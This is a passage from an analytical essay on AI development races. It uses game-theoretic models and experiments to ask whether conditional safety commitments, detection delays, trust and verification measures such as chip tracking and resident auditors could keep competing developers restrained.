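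Qwen's choices also changed with details that should make no difference. In one test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told different stories about the same game. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, so its choices there can hardly count as a strategy.

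Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, and larger or newer models may keep track of the race much better, so its errors don't show that Claude Opus 5 or Gemini-3-Flash misunderstood the game. Those two models weren't given the same test, and their choices alone can't show whether they understood it. The comparison is best read as a record of how the seven models responded to particular prompts, and it gives no basis for predicting how companies would behave.

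### Copying works in both directions

The human results are more directly relevant to conditional safety. A player who copies its rival will copy an unsafe choice as readily as a safe one, whereas advocates of reciprocity tend to picture a careful developer whose example its rivals follow.

Suppose all developers copy their rival's last choice exactly, and half of them start with an unsafe choice. If they meet at random, a quarter of pairs will be safe throughout and a quarter will be unsafe throughout. In the remaining half, each developer will alternate between safe and unsafe choices. Half of all choices will therefore be unsafe in every round, because exact copying preserves the developers' initial average level of care. Copying can raise that level only if the prospect of retaliation persuades more developers to start safely, or if developers that start safely become more common over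 time.

People in the experiment did not copy their rivals exactly. If they were unsafe 47% of the time after a rival's safe choice and 67% after an unsafe one, as estimated above, the effect of a safe start would fade within a few rounds. Two players who both opened safe would each have a 47% chance of being unsafe in the second round, 56% in the third and 58% in the fourth. For two who both opened unsafe, the chance in the fourth round would be 59%. This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats the estimates as causal effects and ignores the lasting difference between people who open safe and people who open unsafe.

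The outcome in such a population depends mostly on how players depart from exact copying. If they always respond to an unsafe choice with an unsafe one but occasionally fail to respond to a safe choice with a safe one, every pair that keeps playing eventually becomes unsafe and stays so. The same kind of shortfall gradually reduces contributions in the group experiments. If players always respond to a safe choice with a safe one and sometimes do so after an unsafe choice too, every pair that keeps playing eventually becomes safe. In the race, participants responded to a safe choice with an unsafe one roughly 47% of the time, and to an unsafe choice with a safe one only about 33% of the time.

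## When a shared disaster makes mutual restraint stable

In a race where a disaster would put every firm out of business, falling behind a careless rival gives no protection.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms interested only in profit can hold each other to a safe pace in such a race if the risk is high enough. Over a range of intermediate risks, though, the same firms could either keep to that pace or race.

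### Choosing a speed

Two firms each choose how fast to develop their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any moment. Safety, meaning alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

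The hazard is the rate at which disaster occurs, so a hazard of 3% a year means roughly a 3% chance of disaster each year. It depends only on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety, so a second firm close behind does not increase it.

When a firm develops at full speed, its own profit grows at rate α and its rival's shrinks at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. There is no finish line or final prize, and each firm sees the other's speed immediately. These assumptions differ greatly from those of the earlier races, so the results do not come from the shared disaster alone.

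### The two cutoffs

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. If both pace, they develop at speed g and run no risk. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and all future profits, per unit of current profit, are worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the hazard λ reduces their value in the same way as extra discounting:

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

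In most versions of the model, the hazard rises as the firms race further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the actual hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together.

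A firm whose rival will race regardless makes a different comparison. By slowing from full speed to g it gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, and its rival's progress costs it the same as before. Slowing down can be worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is above (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs divide the possible risks into three regions:

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
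| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

"Stable" here means a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each firm's rule depends only on the current positions of the firms and of safety, and neither firm could do better by switching rules on its own, whatever those positions are.

The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the middle region exists because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β rises while α stays the same, firms gain less by racing together, so pacing is in their common interest at lower levels of risk. The upper cutoff doesn't move. Firms that mostly take customers from each other would therefore have the most to gain from agreeing to slow down, but a race between them would be as stable as before.

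### An example with both outcomes

Fudenberg and Koh's main example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9, with no unit of time specified. If firms discount future profits at 10% a year, one unit is 30 years. Racing then raises a firm's own profit by about 6.7% a year and lowers its rival's by about 3.3% a year, while the hazard is 3% a year. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, or about 1.7% and 3.3% a year.

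Each firm's payoff is 1/2.5, or 0.40, if both pace and 1/2.9, or 0.345, if both race. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though each firm is 16% better off when both pace.

The reason is easier to see if each firm commits to one policy from the start. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| Value to a firm | Rival always paces | Rival paces until the first breach, then races | Rival always races |
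|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.256 |
| Races | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.345 |

If firms can only always pace or always race, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Unconditional restraint is unstable because a firm gets a higher payoff from racing against a rival that always paces (0.417) than from pacing too (0.40). Racing against a rival that responds to a breach yields only 0.345, so the threat of retaliation makes pacing worthwhile.

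The game becomes a Deadlock when the hazard is below 0.5. Above 1, it is a coordination game, because a firm no longer gains anything by racing, even against a rival that always paces. The experiment's race also had a range of very high risk in which a developer would take precautions whatever its rival did. That range disappears when the disaster is shared, because slowing down alone does not make a firm safer.

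The cutoffs can be very high in a fast-growing industry. Suppose a year of racing doubles a firm's profit, a year of racing by its rival cuts that profit by a third, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of about 14% and 35% a year. Below 14%, even two firms that trusted each other completely would prefer to race, though almost anyone outside the industry would want restraint at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster, and note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the losses to society.

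### What a firm gains by slowing down alone

A firm that slows down while an equally capable rival keeps racing loses profit without reducing the hazard, because the rival's capability then determines the hazard. This is true however high the hazard is.

Racing is unstable above the upper cutoff because the firm in the lead controls the hazard. Above that cutoff, a leader that is level with safety benefits from pacing for a while, even if its rival never slows down, so it would abandon a plan to race from every position. A firm that slows down first therefore has some reason to expect that the rival it lets past will slow down too.

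In the middle region the leader has no such reason to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh's example starts with the leader level with safety and the other firm 0.1 behind, which means the leader earns about 35% more. If the leader paces, its rival draws level after 0.2 units of time, or six years on the 10% scale. What the pause is worth to the leader depends on what happens next:

| Leader's choice | Value per unit of its current profit |
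|---|---|
| Race immediately | 0.345 |
| Pace until the rival draws level, after which both race | 0.340 |
| Pace until the rival draws level, after which both pace | 0.370 |

If its rival goes on racing, the leader has exchanged its lead for six years without risk, which are worth slightly less than the lead. If both then pace, they are free from risk permanently, which is worth more than the lead.

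Company heads who publicly call for everyone to slow down while their own firms keep racing could therefore be entirely sincere.

### Why a leader waits and a follower hurries

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it draws level, so the two firms don't have to slow down at the same time. Its progress raises its own profit and adds no risk while it is behind. Closing the gap also makes waiting more attractive to the leader, because the leader will lose ground for less time.

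Whether the leader waits for its rival depends on the size of its lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other figures, a leader level with safety waits if it earns up to about 2.4 times as much as its rival. A leader further ahead races forever, even though its rival would have paced after catching up.

The outcome also depends on how far the industry has already gone beyond safety. Two firms that are level but ahead of safety can pause until safety catches up, but while they wait they remain exposed to disaster and their profits stop growing. In the same example, they pause only if the wait is no longer than about 0.12 units of time, or 3.7 years on the 10% scale. Otherwise they race forever, even though both follow the rule that would have kept them pacing from an earlier start.

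When the hazard rises gradually, a leader slightly ahead of safety may race a little further before pausing, because the added risk is small at first. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the rival then catches up before safety does, both firms pause, and they pace together from then on.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the example's two cutoffs, from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, a race can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing is also easier to sustain among patient firms when the hazard rises with distance, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

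### Grim trigger, and a milder rule that works as well

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far, which makes grim trigger possible. They prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, two firms that start level with safety can use grim trigger to sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as highly as mutual racing.

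The proof has two parts. First, a firm can always get at least the value of mutual racing by racing, so it will not accept less from pacing. The second part uses the limit on the hazard to show that the threat to race is credible. Below the limit, a firm whose rival races for ever does best to race too. Above it, a firm in the lead might prefer to slow down, so its rival could expect it not to carry out the threat.

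A constant hazard of 0.9 is within the example's limit of 1. In the version of the example that Fudenberg and Koh graph, the hazard keeps rising with distance and eventually exceeds any limit, so the result does not cover that version.

Grim trigger succeeds here partly because the rival speeds up as soon as a firm abandons restraint, so the two stay level and the offender gains nothing. If firms could hide their progress, the offender would have time to build a lead. In the races played in rounds, a firm can gain by playing unsafe in the first round.

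With the profit formula above, grim trigger sustains pacing at exactly the same levels of effective hazard as the milder rule in which followers catch up and leaders wait. The milder rule also lets firms return to pacing after a breach, as long as the offender hasn't gone too far. Grim trigger's advantage is mainly mathematical, since the proof for grim trigger also covers many other ways profits might depend on capability.

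The threat of a permanent race can also enforce arrangements that profit the firms but expose everyone to disaster. If the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and r + λ is less than α, two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. For example, let α be 2, β 1.5, r 0.6, g 1/2 and λ 0.5. Pacing is then worth about 2.9 to each firm and racing about 1.7, but taking turns can be worth more than 10. Each firm tolerates its rival's turn because its own comes later, and both keep to the arrangement because breaking it would start a permanent race.

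At low risk, more elaborate strategies may not sustain restraint either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that below the lower cutoff, firms that start level with safety race forever in every equilibrium if they discount the future heavily enough. With α at 2 and β at 1, this condition requires the sum of r and the effective hazard to exceed 5. The main example's discount rate of 3 is too low for that, so the proof does not rule out more elaborate strategies that would slow those firms.

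### If stopping is permanent

Firms in this model can resume development whenever they like. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can only stop for good. The risk in their model comes from advancing the technology rather than having it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium both stop developing the technology at or before a fixed level. At that level, advancing further is not worth the risk even for a firm whose rival has stopped, so either firm can stop there knowing that the other will too. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops leaves fewer that might continue.

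With the profit formula above, the firms still don't stop until the hazard reaches α, although both would prefer to stop together at α − β. In the main example, they continue until the hazard is 6.7% a year instead of 3.3%. If one firm stopped earlier, the other would continue alone and take some of the first firm's profit. When observation is perfect, making a stop permanent therefore prevents an endless race, but it also removes the threat to resume racing, which could have sustained earlier restraint.

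### Firms that decide only once

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a shared disaster without letting firms respond to each other over time. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of disaster. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

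They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Racing persists for a similar reason in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where slowing down alone does not remove the danger.

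The models differ on what one firm can achieve by slowing down. According to the Harris School's account, if a firm in the one-shot model credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm in the middle region can slow down while its rival keeps racing, because the rival's strategy may be to race from every position. The one-shot result depends on rivals believing the commitment before they choose. It doesn't show whether firms would keep to a slower pace later, which is the problem conditional strategies are meant to solve.

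### More than two firms

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. A simple extension suggests that if each of n − 1 rivals lowered a firm's profit growth by β, the lower cutoff would become (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β) and the upper one would stay at (1 − g)α. In the main example, a third firm would reduce the lower cutoff to zero. All three firms would then prefer pacing at any positive hazard, but racing would remain stable up to a hazard of 1. Adding firms would therefore give them more reason to agree on restraint, but would not make a race less likely.

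Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference coordination might make in a race between three AI companies. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, and they face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all limited the share of computing power they use for research to the level that maximises their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so these figures are illustrations of the incentives, not forecasts of the risk.

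If one company adopts the coordinated share alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common limit. The companies in Gan's model choose a fixed share and cannot threaten to change it, so the model doesn't test conditional restraint. It suggests that there would be a lot to gain from conditional restraint if it worked, and that restraint by one company alone would be a poor substitute.

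### Disagreement about the risk

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem on grim trigger allows firms to have different profits, but each must prefer pacing to racing, so restraint depends on the firm with the least to gain from it. Their model assumes that both firms know the hazard, but disagreement about it would have much the same effect. In the main example, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.4 instead of 0.9 would value racing at about 0.417 and pacing at 0.40, so it would race however worried its rival was.

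Experiments on climate cooperation show that people can cooperate much better when they know where the danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten people had to contribute enough poker chips between them to avoid a loss of €15 each. When they knew that 150 chips were needed, 80% of groups succeeded. The success rate fell to 40% when the number could be anything from 145 to 155, and to zero when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

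The payoffs explain much of this pattern. Each person could buy ten cheap chips, but reaching 150 also required chips that cost €1 each. With a range of 145 to 155, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about nine percentage points. Together with a small payment made for every chip, that is worth about €1.40 to the buyer. With a range of 140 to 160, the chip is worth only about €0.76, less than it costs. Enough uncertainty therefore turns a coordination problem, in which each person's last chip is worth buying, back into a prisoner's dilemma.

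Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could restore cooperation. Forty groups of six played a game for ten rounds, and some groups learned halfway through that the uncertainty about the threshold had narrowed. Narrowing it to within 10% of the threshold increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, but narrowing it to within 30% did not. Nobody in these games could gain by getting ahead of the others, as a firm in a race can, so cooperation may be harder in a race than in these games.

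### Who measures safety

Pacing also requires the firms to agree on how far safety has advanced. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms observe this exactly. Real developers would have to judge whether methods for controlling a system are adequate for its capabilities, and each has a commercial reason to conclude that they are. If two firms disagree, one may believe it is pacing while the other sees a breach, and under grim trigger that disagreement alone would start a permanent race.

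The firms in the model also cannot influence safety and can only wait for it, so the model leaves out the question of who pays for safety research that benefits every firm. In Gan's model, spending more on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe far less than slowing down does. Requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race only from 75% to about 54%.

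Slowing down is not always safer, though. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a system of a given capability from the danger of training a more capable one. If all the danger comes from having the system and is the same at every level of capability, slower development increases the total risk, because the industry spends longer in the dangerous period. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by assuming that the hazard is zero whenever capability is not ahead of safety. If some danger remained even then, the firms would gain less from pacing and would need a stronger reason to keep to it.

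## Seeing what rivals do: delay, error and distrust

A developer that takes precautions only while its rivals do has to find out what they are doing. In the models described so far, it learns a rival's last choice at once and without error, and it can assume that the rival acts in its own interest. In practice, news about a competitor arrives late and is sometimes wrong, and nobody can be sure that the competitor would ever slow down.

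### How long progress can stay hidden

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their pacing model, in which fear of a shared disaster keeps two firms from moving faster than safety work. Each firm now builds its models internally and deploys them after a fixed lag, L. Its rival sees a model only when it is deployed, which is also when the model starts to earn profit and create risk.

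A firm that breaks its restraint can therefore race for a period of L before its rival notices. During that time it develops at speed 1 while the rival develops at speed g, so it builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it never catches up, because neither firm can exceed full speed. With a constant hazard λ, secret racing is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

per unit of current profit, where a = r − α + gβ + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. As before, α and β measure the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profit, and r is the discount rate. The first term covers the secret head start, and the second covers the open race that follows.

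In the main example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2, λ = 0.9), a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Pacing is worth 0.40, and the value of racing in secret depends on the delay:

| Time before the rival finds out | Value of racing in secret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.345 |
| 0.3 units (9 years) | 0.382 |
| 0.61 units (18 years) | 0.400 |
| It never finds out | 0.417 |

The longest delay at which pacing can be sustained, L*, is therefore about 0.61 units of time. With that delay, a cheating firm gains a lead that permanently raises its profit by about 36% over what it would earn in a level race.

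Eighteen years is a generous limit, but it reflects an industry in which a year of racing raises profits by less than 7%. In the fast-growing industry described earlier, a year of racing doubles a firm's profit. If these firms discount future profits at 50% a year (the model requires a high rate when profits grow this fast), the limits are much tighter:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
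|---|---|
| Below 14% | Pacing fails even without a delay |
| 15% | 1 month |
| 20% | 10 months |
| 25% | 22 months |
| 30% | 3.6 years |
| Above 35% | Any delay |

At the highest risks, a firm loses by racing ahead even if its rival never responds, so its restraint doesn't depend on whether the rival would detect the racing. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium however long the delay and whatever the level of risk, because a firm that slows down alone doesn't lower the hazard.

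In the model, a hidden system brings neither benefit nor harm until it is released, which is doubtful for AI. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that leading AI companies are working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. An unreleased system that speeds up research would widen its developer's secret lead, so the tolerable delay would be shorter than these figures suggest. An unreleased system could also cause the disaster, and a rival might then learn of the breach too late to respond.

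### When a stop is permanent and news is slow

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can stop developing their technology only permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before the news of a stop arrives. During the delay, the firm that stopped first makes no progress, its rival's progress reduces its profit, and the danger of disaster continues.

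If the average delay is long enough, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, although both firms would be better off stopping together. Racing without end is then an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in it. With the profit formula of the pacing model and a constant hazard above α, this happens when the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β)/(rα).

In the fast-growing industry, with a hazard of 0.8 a year (about a 55% chance of disaster within a year), firms can tolerate a delay of up to about 18 months. A higher hazard lengthens the delay they can tolerate, because it reduces the value of racing more than the value of stopping. Impatience shortens it. Even when news is slow, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop, so an endless race is not inevitable.

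Faster news rules out the endless race but leaves a smaller problem, because each firm would like to stop second. The second firm keeps advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, so it finishes with a permanent lead. Each may therefore continue past the point where both would gladly stop together, hoping that the other will stop first.

But a firm loses a lot by holding out. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), when detection is fast, a firm that holds out for one average detection delay loses about as much as it gains from stopping second. The firms therefore overshoot only slightly. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

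### How one mistake echoes

In these two models, players may learn late what their rivals did, but what they learn is always accurate. Reciprocity has a different weakness when a player can defect by accident or misread what the other player did.

If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they start taking turns defecting, just as a conditionally safe developer and an unsafe-first reciprocator take turns being unsafe. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

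A second mistake can end this exchange, but it is as likely to leave both players defecting as to restore cooperation. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter with both defecting. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives each player's average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25. The error rate doesn't appear in this formula because rarer mistakes only make the pair move more slowly from one pattern to another. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) also found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

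Two conditionally safe developers would behave in the same way, and their mistakes would multiply. If each choice has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 5% of all choices are unsafe in a nine-round race and about 29% in a 100-round race. With a 5% chance of error, the share in nine rounds is 19%.

### Generosity and contrition

One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which retaliates against only two-thirds of defections with Axelrod's payoffs. A single mistake then leads to an average of two more defections before the players cooperate again.

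Two-thirds is the lowest rate of retaliation that still deters defection in a long game, because at that rate the expected loss from retaliation (two-thirds of 3) equals the gain of 2 from defecting. A player can therefore forgive up to a third of defections and still deter them, which fits Molander's conclusion that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without inviting exploitation.

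A second remedy, contrite tit-for-tat, depends on who was at fault. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating while the other player retaliates once. Under a third rule, Pavlov, a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a mistake, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

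*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these remedies in tournaments and simulations. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrition was even better at quickly restoring cooperation among players that had adapted to it.

Contrition works only if the offender knows that it offended. Boerlijst and colleagues show that when one contrite player wrongly believes that the other has defected, each sees itself as the injured party, and they retaliate in turn indefinitely. The following table applies the rules to two developers, A and B, who are both safe in the first round. It shows who is unsafe in each later round:

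| Rule and error | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, A slips in round 2 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Contrite, A slips in round 2 | A | B | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Pavlov, A slips in round 2 | A | Both | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Contrite, B misreads A's safe choice in round 2 | Nobody | B | A | B | A |

The last row is a serious problem for safety work, where companies can honestly disagree about whether a precaution was adequate. Pavlov recovers from both misreadings and slips, but it does badly against a rival that never takes precautions, because it returns to safety after each round in which both were unsafe.

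People become more forgiving when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In most versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Participants learned when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

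In the versions with this error rate where cooperation could be an equilibrium, participants cooperated 63% to 77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. The successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing. But forgiveness did not fully offset more frequent errors. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, participants cooperated 82% of the time when the computer reversed one choice in 16, but only 59% when it reversed one in eight.

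### Whether a race leaves time to forgive

A mistake can have more lasting effects in a race than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where restored cooperation is as good as it was before the mistake. A developer that skips precautions by mistake in a race is still half a step ahead once cooperation resumes, and that lead can decide who wins the prize.

Generosity usually doesn't solve this problem. If both developers forgive a third of unsafe choices, the developer that slipped is still ahead at the end of the exchange that follows in 60% of cases, and the two are level in the other 40%. Under Pavlov, the developer that slipped always stays ahead, because both are unsafe in the next round and so advance equally. Contrition is the only one of these rules that reliably restores both safety and equal positions, because the injured developer retaliates once and regains its half step.

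Even contrition can repair a slip only if the race lasts another round. The race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed lasts at least five rounds, so the injured developer can always make up for a slip in the first four. After a later slip, there is a 20% chance that the race ends before the developer can respond.

This gives a dishonest developer an opportunity. Suppose it is deliberately unsafe in the fifth round, calls it a mistake and accepts one retaliation. At a maximum setback risk of 60%, it can expect to earn about 64, compared with 59 for staying safe. At 90%, it can still expect about 61. Doing the same in any of the first four rounds would lose it money at either level of risk. A rule of accepting apologies therefore becomes exploitable only later in this race.

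Developers lose much less by forgiving a rival if they divide the prize in proportion to their progress, because half a step of progress is then worth very little.

Waiting for better evidence can also keep a developer from retaliating by mistake, but it adds to the detection delay. In the fast-growing industry, firms facing a hazard of 25% a year have 22 months to notice and confirm a breach. At 15% they have one month, so they would have to choose between acting on weak evidence and letting a cheating rival profit.

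### A rival that might never stop

Even a firm with accurate and timely news about its rival is uncertain how the rival will react if the firm stops. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is one of two types. One type would stop if it knew its rival had stopped, and the other never stops. Each firm knows only the probability that its rival is the first type, and Fudenberg and Koh treat this probability as trust. The hazard is high enough that two firms of the first type would prefer to stop together immediately.

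With the figures of their numerical example and an average detection delay of two units of time, trust falls into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms stop at once, or they race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Willing firms can still stop at once, and a long race between them becomes less likely as trust rises |

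In the middle zone, a firm will stop at an agreed moment if it expects a willing rival to do the same, but it will not stop first. In the top zone, stopping first is worthwhile. If trust is 50%, then in any equilibrium the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because, in this extreme example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, so even a small chance that the rival will respond justifies stopping. In the fast-growing industry with a hazard of 0.8 a year, stopping together is worth only about twice as much. If news of a stop takes six months on average to arrive, firms in that industry race until disaster unless each believes there is at least a 53% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Instant detection lowers this threshold to 28%, but not to zero, because a firm that stops still loses if its rival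 will never stop.

Better detection can also make early stopping harder. When firms plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Slow news discourages this because the risk of disaster continues throughout the long wait. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so a firm that doubts its rival prefers to check first, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

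Faster news has the opposite effect on a firm considering whether to go first, since a willing rival will follow sooner. At intermediate levels of trust, an improvement in detection can therefore undermine simultaneous stopping before it makes going first worthwhile. This is what happens in the fast-growing industry if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at 70%:

| Average time before a stop becomes known | What willing firms can do |
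|---|---|
| More than 19 months | Stop together, or race until disaster |
| 10 to 19 months | Only race until disaster |
| Less than 10 months | One can stop first, and the other will follow |

In this example, the reversal occurs only when trust is between about 66% and 75%. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the range is about 7% to 12%. Outside these ranges, faster detection helps or makes no difference. The result is a reason to be wary of small improvements in monitoring between rivals with moderate trust, but a weak argument against monitoring in general. A mechanism that made both firms stop at the same time, and that neither could back out of, would also remove the temptation to wait.

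### What AI developers would have to show each other

In these models, a firm needs to observe only its rival's speed or last choice. An AI company would need to know about its rivals' training runs, unreleased models, research and safety precautions.

Large training runs are the easiest to observe because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the verification measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They expect that inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic could keep declared data centres within agreed limits, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. They also think authorities could track new chips from the factory, because very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

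Undeclared chips are the weakest point. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to locate 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large facilities, so a government with inspectors and intelligence agencies could find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. These assessments cover technical feasibility, not whether companies and states would accept the measures.

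Hidden data centres are a greater concern between hostile states than between well-known companies, whose large sites are hard to conceal. But a satellite image of a company's data centre doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a declared cluster, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret the records to judge how the owner used the chips. The method does not address undeclared chips.

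Research is harder to observe than training. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a company that wants to exploit its discoveries eventually needs a larger cluster, which is easier to detect. There are also few human researchers at the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands, which makes interviews and whistleblowing practical. This advantage will shrink if AI systems take over most of the research, because such systems are easy to copy and harder for outsiders to detect than people.

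For unreleased models, the best evidence comes from outsiders who work inside the company. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research, some of which are not ready for use. One is to place full-time auditors in the companies that pose the greatest risk, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is to have an AI system review all of a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the system saw all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. Companies could also submit regular statements of compliance from at least five employees in different divisions, and whistleblowers could receive rewards.

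Fudenberg and Koh suggest a similar role for embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems. An evaluator that tracks a company's internal progress shortens the time that a breach stays hidden. In the fast-growing industry with a hazard of 20% a year, rivals cannot safely pace if a company releases each model a year after building it, because that delay exceeds the ten-month limit. Monthly reports on the company's internal models would solve that problem. The evaluator would not have to reveal how the models work, only whether the company was keeping to the agreed pace, but it would have to tell rivals this, and the company must not be able to block an unfavourable report.

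Precautions are the hardest to verify. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and most of Scher's mechanisms, are meant to detect forbidden development, so they would not show whether a company doing permitted work had tested its models properly. A resident auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests it had promised, but judging whether those tests were good enough would require expertise and agreed standards. Without such standards, even full access to a company's records would not rule out the misreadings that contrition cannot repair. A promise to limit something outsiders can measure, such as the computing power used for training, would therefore be easier to make conditional than a general promise to be careful.

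## Agreements and penalties in place of retaliation

When a conditionally safe developer retaliates by dropping its precautions, it adds a second unsafe developer to a race that may already endanger every firm, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It also leaves the offender with its early lead. A developer could instead keep taking precautions and respond to a rival's unsafe development by slowing that rival down.

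A promise of restraint is unlikely to last without a penalty for breaking it. In Gan's model of three AI companies, if all three hold their research to the level that is best for them jointly, a company that finishes a month sooner raises its expected payoff by about 2.75%, mostly because it is more likely to win the prize. Its share of the added danger reduces that payoff by less than 0.1%. A penalty would therefore have to take away roughly 2.7% of the company's expected payoff for each month gained. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no penalties.

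### Sanctions and rewards between developers

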